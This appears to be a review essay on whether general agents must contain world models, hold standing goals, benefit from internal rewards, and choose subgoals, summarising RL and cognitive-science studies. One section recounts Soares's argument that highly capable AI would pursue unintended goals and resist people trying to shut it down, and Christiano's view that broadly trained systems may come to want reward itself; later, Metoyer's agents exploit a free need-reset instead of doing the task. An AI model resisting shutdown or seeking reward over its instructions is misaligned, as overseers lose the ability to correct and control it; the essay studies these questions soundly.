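Nayebi generalizes this. Average regret over pairs of histories is at least c/2 times the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. If c = 2/3 and average regret is 0.02, the robot can merge such histories in at most 6% of cases.

The same argument applies to conditions that last across errands. Suppose the building's doors are locked on some days and open on others, and the robot can't see from the corridor which kind of day it is. If the same question has opposite confident answers on the two kinds of day, a robot with low regret must keep track of which kind it is. Nayebi compares such regime-tracking variables to emotions and bodily drives, because they would influence behaviour across many tasks at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

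This is the closest these theorems come to motivation, but they don't require the agent to have any. A regime variable lets the robot predict correctly that it will not reach the charger on a low battery, but the proof would apply equally to a robot that was indifferent to reaching it. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same bets must have matching memories, apart from relabelling, if neither makes distinctions that the bets don't require. An experimenter could still give two such agents different goals to pursue.

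### Hidden states and uneven skill

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that randomize and to worlds they see only in part. Regret must then stay below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two branches always gets at least half the best success rate while revealing nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler probe goals are enough, such as a choice between several openings in a row and several failures in a row.

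In the extension to partial observation, the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so a blindfolded robot could, oddly, achieve one without knowing it had done so. Because there is no time limit, its best strategy would be to commit to the more likely branch and then wander at random until it had bumped into the door often enough. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing useful could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

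In Nayebi's version for partial observation, the bets are only about future observations. A plain bet shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not how much more likely. To recover the probability itself, the experimenter offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then repeats the offer with different odds. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

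Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent is equally reliable everywhere. They consider agents that choose without randomizing, based only on the current state. Given any regret limit short of total failure, a suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess accuracy one transition at a time. If the agent has low regret on probe goals about one door, its choices determine that door's probability p to within roughly 1/(2n) + δp(1 − p), however badly it does elsewhere.

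In a simulated maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their check, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probabilities, so it works only in a world the tester already knows. The maze results suggest that a generalist trained on hundreds of errands would have a patchy world model, accurate at the places its errands depend on.

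### A goal given as input and a standing goal

In all the theorems about general agents, the goal is given to the agent as an input. The agent is a rule that takes in a history and a goal and returns an action, and the experimenter can change the goal at will. Similarly, a car's navigation system has detailed information about roads and can plan a route to any address, but has no destination until someone enters one. A standing goal, by contrast, is one that an agent carries from task to task and pursues regardless of its current instructions. For example, a robot that drifts toward coins when told to go to the exit has a standing goal.

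Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour and a world model and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues' method takes behaviour and a goal and infers the world model. Because it takes the goal as given, it can't discover a goal of the agent's own.

The method depends on the robot pursuing each goal it is given. Its switch to beeping at k = 3 is evidence about the door only if it is trying to achieve that goal. If it had a standing aversion to flashing its light, it would switch too early, and the experimenter would infer the wrong probability. Low regret limits this interference, so good performance on a wide range of instructions is some evidence against a standing goal that often overrides them.

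It is not evidence against a standing goal that the agent serves by following instructions, such as getting a high score. It is also not evidence against a standing goal that affects behaviour only when the agent has no instruction or is in a context the tests didn't cover.

### Does skill at long tasks require wanting something?

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that skill at long tasks and wanting things go together. Language models were then poor at long projects and showed little sign of desires, and Soares considered these more or less the same fact. Soares defined an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it.

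The argument depends on the world being unpredictable. Nobody can write a complete plan for a long research project in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible experimental result. So the system has to deal with setbacks as they arise and return to the same target each time. If a project meets 20 setbacks, a system that returns to its target after each one with probability 0.9 finishes about 12% of the time, while one that returns with probability 0.99 finishes about 82%.

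Soares added that the target need not be the one the designers trained for, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having offspring. Soares therefore expected an AI capable of very large projects to pursue something its designers had not intended and to be good at overcoming obstacles in general, including people who tried to shut it down.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it worked just as well when asked about Y, its skill would be knowing which actions lead to which results, and whoever wrote the request would control the target. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so they met Soares's definition in this weak sense. Christiano argued that the case for danger needs wants that people can't set or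 test, and that Soares's argument was persuasive because it switched between this weak meaning and the stronger one.

The theorems support Soares on the need for knowledge. An agent that succeeds at goals with many steps must have information about the consequences of its actions, while a short-sighted agent need not. The robot with the stiff door also tries the door again after every failed push, so it wants the outcome in the behaviorist sense while it has that goal. But it drops the goal as soon as the experimenter supplies another, so Christiano is right that skill at long tasks does not logically require a standing goal. Training might still tend to produce one, but the theorems don't cover training.

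Others in the discussion disagreed about which part of a system keeps pursuing the goal. One sceptic imagined a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates each hour of the AI's work by how well it seems to serve the project. Such training might produce a system that aims for the reviewer's approval of its next step, while the project as a whole stays on course. The sceptic compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. A defender of Soares answered that the whole setup still wants the outcome, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. Both accepted that heavy use of reinforcement learning would make that control less certain.

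Another critic pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if someone tips over the board. It persists only against obstacles within the game. So whether a system wants something in the behaviorist sense depends on which obstacles the observer includes, and a long task doesn't necessarily involve many kinds of obstacle.

Christiano expected some systems to acquire standing goals, but he linked this more to competence across many contexts than to the length of tasks. He thought a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanies reward or that reward helped it to get during training. Varying the goals in training rules out coins, exits and most other candidates for a standing goal, but not reward, which is present in every task. However, a robot that simply takes each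 instruction as its target earns just as much reward, so the argument needs a further reason why training would favour the reward-seeker.

Experiments could separate length from breadth by training some agents on one errand of a thousand steps and others on hundreds of errands of ten steps. Standing goals should appear mainly in the first group if length produces them, and mainly in the second if breadth does. To detect these goals, an experimenter could give an agent an instruction that no longer earns reward while leaving another source of reward within reach. An agent that treats the instruction as its goal would carry it out anyway, while one with a standing goal of reward would go to the other source.

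## Why would a limited agent do better with goals other than its designer's?

A designer who wants a robot to deliver coins would naturally reward it for delivering them. No other reward could do better if the robot had unlimited time to learn and unlimited ability to plan. But a robot with a short life, poor sensors or a limited ability to plan may deliver more coins if it is also rewarded for something else, such as opening doors or visiting neglected rooms. Economists have found a similar result in models of evolved tastes, for animals that misjudge their surroundings. Researchers in reinforcement learning have searched directly for the best reward.

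### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, hold the agent fixed and ask which reward function would make it do best by the designer's standard. Their answer, the optimal reward, is

best reward = arg max over r in R of 𝔼_M 𝔼_h [F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here A is the agent, including its senses, memory and learning rule, and R is the set of reward functions it could use. P is the distribution of environments, and M is one environment drawn from it. A(r) is the agent when it learns from reward r, and h is the history of everything it observes and does during a life in M. F is fitness, the designer's objective, which assigns each history a number, such as the number of coins delivered. The two 𝔼s are averages, one over environments and one over chance events within a life. "Arg max" picks the reward with the highest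 average fitness.

Suppose two otherwise identical robots are rewarded for coins, and the second also gets a small reward for each new room. In a small maze, the first delivers 10 coins in its life and the second delivers 9, because it wastes some time on rooms. In a large maze, the first never finds a coin and the second delivers 6. If the two mazes are equally common, the averages are 5 and 7.5 coins, so the coin-and-room reward is better. If 90% of mazes are small, the averages are 9.0 and 8.7, so the coin-only reward is better.

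Solving the problem takes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent spends its life learning to collect as much of a given reward as it can in one environment. In the outer search, the designer or evolution tries different rewards over many such lives and keeps the one that led to the highest average fitness. Only the reward carries over between lives, so each new agent must learn its environment from scratch. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture what all the environments have in common and the inner search to capture what is particular to each one.

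Because R includes a reward equal to fitness, the optimal reward can never do worse than that one on average. Tests are needed to find out when it does better and what it rewards.

### A reward for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues ran both searches in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which makes six possible environments, and the boxes stay in place throughout an agent's life. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat at once or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

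The agent uses Q-learning, which gradually estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values between −1 and 1 to combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best eating-only one, which depends only on whether the agent has just eaten.

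| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating-only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: eating-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
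| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is always available, the best reward function gives the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, although only eating counts toward fitness. It also gives more for eating when both boxes are open. An agent with this reward function runs back and forth between the boxes and eats at each, while an agent rewarded only for eating mostly stays beside one box until it closes. Running back and forth is better because the trip takes fewer steps than the 10 a box takes, on average, to close. With some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

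When the boxes start out empty, the eating-only reward is −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever the agent does. The best reward gives a hungry agent −0.01 on steps when a box is half-open and −0.05 on all others. The agent can increase its reward only by opening boxes, so it learns where they are and how to get between them, and it can exploit the food as soon as it appears.

Part of the benefit of changing a reward doesn't depend on rewarding anything to do with the boxes. A Q-learning agent starts with estimates of each action's value close to zero, so a small penalty for hunger soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. The eating-only rewards in the table already include this penalty, and the best rewards still outperform them.

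The box-opening agent only partly passes the test for having a goal. If an experimenter moved a box midway through the agent's life, the agent would at first run to the old corner, because Q-learning stores responses instead of planning. Yet new agents with the same reward learn to open boxes in whichever corners they find them. The reward determines which outcome the agents learn to reach, even though each agent reaches it by habit.

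### Limits on planning and sight

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varies an agent's limits while keeping the designer's objective the same. The agent is a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

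In one experiment the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, the designer's reward makes every plan look equally worthless, and the bird moves at random. The researchers therefore let the bird's internal reward combine two parts:

a × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is zero if the bird repeats an action immediately, half of b if it last took the action two steps ago, and nine tenths of b if it last took it ten steps ago. A positive b therefore makes the bird search systematically.

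Sorg and colleagues found the best values of a and b separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can affect its behaviour. At depths between 1 and 7, the internal reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. The benefit vanished at depth 8, where the bird can plan a full route to the worm from anywhere in the grid.

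In another experiment the bird can plan without limit but can't see the worm until they are in the same square. It also treats what it sees now as the whole situation, so it can't use its memory of which corridors it has already checked. Sorg and colleagues ran each bird for 200,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
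| Random moves | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

With the designer's reward, the bird gets stuck because its world model keeps predicting food where the bird has found it before, while the next worm always appears in a different corridor. The best internal reward gives eating a weight of a = 0.147 and novelty a weight of b = 0.989. An action the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating adds. Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the bird cared mainly about novelty, but the researchers chose them to maximize the number of worms it eats.

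The bird with the designer's reward is a weak baseline. A bird with the best internal reward gets over 8,000 times as many worms, but a bird that moves at random already gets about 700 times as many. In their theory, Sorg and colleagues compare the best agents a designer could build within the limits, but in their experiments they use a conventional agent without searching for its best settings. A designer who kept the original reward but made the bird explore occasionally might have closed part of the gap.

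Internal rewards can also keep an agent away from situations its model predicts poorly. In one grid, the bird's location sensor can't distinguish two squares inside a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues let the internal reward depend on how poorly the bird's model had predicted and how often the bird had tried each action. The best reward penalized bad predictions, so the bird went the long way around, and worms per step rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895. In another grid, a fan blows the bird away from the worm in a way its model can't represent. A similar reward there raised worms per step from 0.0335 to 0.0806.

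These two rewards were almost interchangeable. The bird scored 0.0782 in the windy grid with the dark-room reward, and 0.0896 in the dark-room grid with the windy-grid reward. The grids differ, but the bird has the same kind of imperfect model in both. This suggests that an agent facing many environments could benefit from a lasting preference that compensates for one of its own weaknesses, since it has that weakness in all of them.

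### What happens when the limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in many environments, the best limited agent with a freely chosen reward outperforms the best one that must use the designer's reward. They expect no such advantage for an unlimited agent, which could maximize the designer's reward directly. The benefit of a different reward should therefore shrink as designers build better agents. It may not shrink steadily, because an agent that is too limited, like the bird at planning depth 0, can't make use of a better reward.

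Broad training spreads an agent's capacity over more tasks. This could make it more useful for the agent to have internal rewards that differ from its designer's, unless the capacity for each task becomes so small that no reward helps.

The conjecture compares different agents, each with rewards that someone chose to suit its limits. It doesn't predict that one agent's goals will move toward the designer's as the agent improves. If the designer gave the short-sighted bird perfect vision and memory but left its weights at 0.147 and 0.989, the bird would become better at collecting reward for neglected actions, and might pass up worms to do so.

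The conjecture also doesn't apply directly to goals that an agent learns. The outer search keeps a reward because agents given that reward score well over their lifetimes. A network trained on the designer's reward may also learn to pursue another goal, but no outer search has tested whether that goal helps. It might be a useful stand-in, or it might be a preference that did no harm during training, such as one for the north-east corner.

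### Rewards fitted across many lives

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, later gave the outer search more freedom by evolving small computer programs to serve as rewards. The agent had to drink before it could eat, only eating counted toward its score, and the positions of food and water varied between lives. Agents given the evolved rewards scored higher than agents rewarded for eating and agents given the best reward from an earlier exhaustive search. Adding up to four irrelevant random numbers as inputs slowed evolution only a little.

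In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write that searching for a reward function may be especially useful when an agent faces a distribution of environments, a changing environment, or a short life. According to the bibliographer W. Langdon's notes on their results, the improvement was slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changed or lives were short.

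In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) calculated how a small change to the reward would alter what an agent learns, and adjusted the reward to raise the agent's score over its whole life. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's entire history, while the agent starts each life behaving randomly.

In one of their tasks, the agent chooses among three objects whose values stay fixed across the episodes of a life but change between lives. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. In a single episode C is the best choice, since it averages 0.25 and A averages 0. But an agent that knows the values of A and C and always takes the better one averages about 0.40. Trying A once therefore gives up 0.25 on average but gains about 0.15 in every later episode, so the gains exceed the loss within two more episodes.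 The learned reward made the agent curious about A and C, whose values were worth finding out, and then encouraged it to keep choosing the better one. It penalized B throughout, which gave the agent a fixed aversion to the object that was never good.

The learned reward also encouraged intermediate steps that were useful in every life. When agents needed a key to open any box, the learned reward led them to fetch the key, although the key had no value of its own. Agents with only the designer's reward never learned to open a box. When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for choosing its current favourite a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster.

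Zheng and colleagues also compared transferring a reward with transferring behaviour. RL², a method that trains a network to adapt its behaviour over an agent's lifetime, did better than the learned reward when the agent's controls stayed the same. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did poorly, but new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also worked when agents could move diagonally as well, and when they used a different learning algorithm. An inherited goal is therefore most useful when the ways of reaching it vary, much as Robson argued for animals.

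### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether these tendencies could help a learner. They gave Q-learning agents the internal reward

w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

where r is the designer's reward, Q is the value that the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The researchers searched for the best weights and aspirations in 7-by-7 grids where food is worth 1 and poison −1. In the table, "food stays" means that the agent can remain at the food once it finds it. "Agent returns" means that the agent lands at a random place after each visit and must find its way back. "Food moves" means that the food changes corner every 1,250 steps. The scores are average totals of the designer's reward over a life, and lives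 differ in length between columns.

| Internal reward | Food stays | Agent returns | Food moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward only | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 757 | 2,846 |

Comparing each reward with an aspiration level helps the agent leave squares that have no food. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square earns −0.95, so the agent moves on to squares it hasn't tried, whose estimated value is still zero. Food earns 0.05, which is enough to keep the agent there. When the food moves, the old square starts to earn −0.95, and the agent soon leaves. An agent with only the designer's reward gets 0 there and takes much longer to lower its high estimate of the square's value.

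The aspiration level has to suit the environment. If it is too high, the agent becomes pessimistic about everything it tries and learns a poor strategy. If it is too low, such as −0.1, every empty square earns a reward of 0.1, and the agent may never look for food. Dubey and colleagues treat internal reward as a rough measure of happiness and observe that the highest-scoring agents tended to be moderately unhappy.

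Comparison subtracts the same aspiration from every reward. In a task that never ends, this leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged, so it helps the agent learn the designer's task without giving it a different one. Habituation subtracts the expected value, which changes the ranking. In the agents' learning rule, it has the same long-run effect as dividing the discount factor by 1 + w₂. With a discount of 0.99 and w₂ = 0.1, the agent would value rewards as if the discount were 0.90, so a reward ten steps away would keep about 35% of its value instead of 90%. This makes a habituating agent more short-sighted, which may help when the food keeps moving but could hurt when a task needs a long detour.

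### Limits or variety?

Researchers chose the inputs to most of these rewards. Singh and colleagues included the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them. Sorg and colleagues included the time since an action because they expected systematic exploration to help. Their searches found the best weights for these inputs but couldn't have produced a drive that nobody had thought of. This objection applies less to the evolved programs and neural networks, which could combine their inputs in many more ways, but they were tested only in small grids.

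Most of these studies never compared narrow with broad distributions, which is a bigger problem for the question of breadth. The boxes experiment used all six layouts throughout. In a single layout, a reward for standing in a particular corner that held a box would have helped in every life. Across the six layouts, each corner has a box in only three, so variety should favour a reward for boxes over a reward for corners. The experiment couldn't test this because its rewards couldn't depend on location. The bird needed a different reward even in a single grid, so limits alone can make one worthwhile.

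Guo, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, varied the objective within an agent's lifetime. The agent looked for food in a small maze and repaired a shelter that kept breaking. It faced sequences of 200 tasks that differed in the reward for a meal and the penalty for a broken shelter. The agent could plan only two steps ahead, and its internal reward added a bonus or penalty for visiting places it hadn't been to recently.

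The best setting ranged from a strong bonus for visiting neglected places to a strong penalty. The agent did best with a bonus when food mattered most, and with a penalty that kept it near the shelter when the shelter mattered most. Guo and colleagues compared an agent that carried its latest internal reward into the next task with one that learned which internal reward suited each objective. The second agent scored higher whether tasks averaged 50, 200 or 500 steps. When tasks averaged 500 steps, carrying over the latest reward was worse than starting each task with the designer's reward.

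Having varied goals therefore doesn't always favour a permanent taste for novelty. If novelty helps with some objectives and hurts with others, a limited agent does better to adjust its taste to the current objective. A permanent taste should be more useful when the same means help with nearly every task, as the key did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Guo and colleagues didn't vary the number of objectives, so they can't show at what point learning to match the taste to each objective becomes worthwhile.

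Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated animals in different environments. The animals inherit rewards for food and for movement, learn during their lives, and reproduce more when they have more energy. No central search picks the best reward. In the baseline environment, the reward for food became positive in nearly all animals, but selection can produce opposite rewards for movement even under identical conditions. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three of five runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewarding movement may help newborn animals explore, although it wastes energy in those that have already learned to find food.

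When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five runs. Average lifespan and food intake were close to the baseline, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the change. When food stayed clustered around the centre, almost no consistent rewards evolved, but that environment was also much easier. Changing surroundings may therefore strengthen selection for some rewards, although these experiments didn't compare a few environments with many.

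### When an agent can satisfy its own needs

In all these searches, the agent had to act on its surroundings to earn reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested agents that could also reset their own needs. The main task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. Any fall in the total drive, which was the sum of the squared needs, counted as reward.

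At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key removes one need and earns about 0.25, while resetting all three earns 0.75 at once. When the needs grow later, the agent loses reward that the next reset only restores, so it can never earn more than 0.75 in total from relief. Reaching the goal adds more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also finishing the task. An agent that optimized its reward would therefore still do the designer's task.

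The trained agents mostly failed to do so. Without the reset, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task, and with it only 2 of 80 did. In a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none. Three versions of the main task under matching training settings show how much the reset mattered:

| Reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
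| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |

The failing agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they hadn't learned to press the reset over and over. In the last row of the table, they used it in about 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected from random choice. But each press removed every need, so they still collected more than 90% of the available relief. Metoyer suggests that frequent relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

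A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised the number of successful runs to only 3 of 20, while a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep resetting their needs under the larger penalty.

Metoyer designed these needs by hand and makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards, but the results show how much the value of an internal reward can depend on the actions available. The same needs were better than the task reward alone when the agent couldn't reset them, and worse when it could. An outer search that covered only environments without a reset could therefore select a reward that fails once the agent can reset its needs. Searching across a wider range of environments would expose this weakness only if some of them included a reset.

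## Which subgoals does a limited planner keep when it faces many tasks?

The key in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had no value of its own, yet agents did better when an internal reward led them to fetch it. A planner can also choose intermediate targets, or subgoals, for itself because they make a long problem easier to solve. Someone who rarely walks from work to the post office might first plan a route to a familiar café, then plan the rest from there.

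In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) propose that if a planner has to use the same subgoals for every task in its environment, it should keep the ones that save the most planning without making routes much longer. They call this account resource-rational task decomposition.

### The calculation

The calculation has three steps. First, the planner uses some search method to find a route from a place s to a subgoal z. The value of that leg is

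r(s, z) = −(average steps in the route) − (average time spent finding it)

Second, the planner chains legs together until it reaches its final target g. With a set of subgoals Z, the best it can do from s is

V(s, g) = max over z in Z or z = g of [ r(s, z) + V(z, g) ], where V(g, g) = 0

The planner can always choose z = g, which means ignoring its subgoals and searching for the whole route at once. Third, the value of the set Z is the average over tasks:

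V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) · V(s, g)

Here p(s, g) is the task distribution, the share of trips that go from s to g. The best set is the one with the highest V(Z).

Suppose five places, A to E, stand in a row, one step apart, and the number of computations needed to find a route is the square of its length. Planning the four steps from A to E then takes 16 computations. A planner that keeps C as a subgoal can plan A to C and then C to E, which takes 4 + 4 = 8.

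If the only task is A to B, no place lies between them and no subgoal can help. If all ten pairs of places are equally common, C lies between the endpoints of four pairs (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E). B lies between the endpoints of three (A–C, A–D and A–E), and so does D, by symmetry. The costs are:

| Subgoal kept | Planning cost of all ten trips | Average steps plus planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 7.0 |
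| B | 38 | 5.8 |
| C | 32 | 5.2 |
| D | 38 | 5.8 |

C is the best single subgoal, but this depends on how often each trip occurs as well as on how many kinds of trip there are. If trips between A and C become more common while the other nine stay equally frequent, B becomes a better subgoal than C once A–C trips make up about 31% of the total. A planner that travels only between A and C should keep B, because C is already an endpoint of every trip.

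Subgoals can help even a planner with only one task. If that task is to get from A to E, keeping C as a subgoal halves the planning it has to do. Having more varied tasks changes which subgoals are worth keeping, favouring places that help with many trips over places that help with one.

How much a subgoal helps also depends on the search method. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the account, includes a planner that checks places in order of their distance from the start. The paper measures this planner's effort by counting the places closer to the start than the target is. On the row of five, counting each trip in both directions, the planner makes 46 checks without a subgoal, 44 with C and 45 with B or D. C is still the best subgoal, but it saves only two checks. In a larger open grid, a well-placed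 subgoal cut the number of squares this kind of search visited from 49 to 26. A subgoal can hinder a planner that wanders at random until it hits its target, because such a planner may reach the target without passing through the subgoal.

The equations include no penalty for holding a subgoal, so adding one can never lower V(Z). A planner that kept B, C and D would do even better on the row of five. Researchers therefore have to decide how many subgoals the planner may have, and the account then predicts which ones it will keep.

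### Subroutines that many tasks share

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) gives a different reason for breaking tasks up. Its agent stores subroutines, such as a way of getting to a particular doorway, and can reuse them across tasks. The best hierarchy lets the agent find the right behaviour for a task or subtask in the fewest trial-and-error attempts, on a geometric average. Solway and colleagues prove that the same hierarchy also gives the shortest description of all the right behaviours together.

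Suppose several errands pass through a corridor with three junctions and four possible moves at each. Specifying the right moves takes 2 bits per junction, or 6 bits per errand. A subroutine for the corridor also takes 6 bits to specify, but only once. After that, selecting it from five options (the four moves and the subroutine) takes about 2.3 bits per errand.

| Errands that use the corridor | Bits without a subroutine | Bits with one |
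|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 29.2 |

On this account, a subroutine is worthwhile only if the agent uses it more than once. Correa and colleagues instead assume that the planner solves every task from scratch, so a subgoal can help even with a single task.

Badly chosen subgoals can make an agent learn more slowly than it would with none. In a simulated building with four rooms, Solway and colleagues gave one agent subroutines for reaching the doorways and another agent subroutines for reaching certain corners. Compared with an agent that had no subroutines, the doorway agent learned a new route faster and the corner agent learned it more slowly.

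They then tested whether people find the good hierarchies. Forty people learned which of a town's ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map, and then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves joined by a single link. People picked the two locations at the ends of that link as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. In another experiment, thirty-five people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the regions of the best hierarchy. Seventeen people mostly took that solution, and seven mostly took the other.

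The bus stop is weaker evidence about planning than it looks, because a good place for a bus to take people may not be a useful subgoal for planning. When Correa and colleagues applied their 2020 model to the same town, no subgoal made planning more efficient.

### Which places people choose

In a 2023 study, Correa and colleagues compared theories on all 11,117 connected maps of eight places. Most earlier studies had used a few maps with an obvious bottleneck, on which the theories agree. One version of the planning-cost model searches one step deep, then two, and so on until it finds the target. Across the full set of maps, its predictions were much like those of a simpler measure, betweenness centrality, which is how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. On the row of five, betweenness is 4 for C and 3 for B.

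The researchers then tested people on 30 of the maps. Of the 952 who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included. Each person made 30 longer trips on one map. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen did not help people navigate, and during a trip they saw only the connections from their current place. They then answered three kinds of question: which place they would visit along the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

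The table shows how much better each theory predicts people's answers than random guessing does. The numbers are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better within each column.

| Basis of the prediction | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Solway and colleagues' hierarchy | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
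| How often people had visited each place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |

Betweenness predicted the answers best on all three questions, with planning cost second. Central places tend to be familiar, so the researchers added short filler trips to less-visited places. Familiarity then predicted the answers less well than centrality did. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for finding the subgoals that would save the most planning. It is unclear how people could estimate betweenness, since calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places.

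People's answers were only loosely related to the routes they had taken. When a trip had several equally short routes, 75.4% of the routes people took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5% expected from choosing among those routes at random. People who named subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes, with a correlation of −0.29 between how often they named subgoals and how long their routes were. But the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, and the questions came some minutes after the trips.

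### Different tasks on the same map

Neither group tested whether changing the tasks changes the subgoals. Solway and colleagues' theory applies to any set of tasks, but in their experiments they always assumed that all trips between pairs of places were equally likely. Correa and colleagues made the same assumption when they calculated their predictions.

Tomov and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, varied the tasks on a fixed map. In their model, people sort places into clusters, plan a route between clusters first, and then fill in the details. The model puts two places in the same cluster if trips often start at one and end at the other.

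In the first experiment, 87 people travelled around a subway with ten stations in a loop, which has no bottleneck. A quarter of the 80 training trips went from station 1 to 3, a quarter from 4 to 6, a quarter from 10 to 7, and the rest had random endpoints. These trips should produce three clusters: 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. Participants then had to go from station 6 to station 1, which takes five steps in either direction. The route through station 5 crosses one boundary between clusters, and the route through station 7 crosses two. As the model predicted, 58 of the 87 set off toward station 5.

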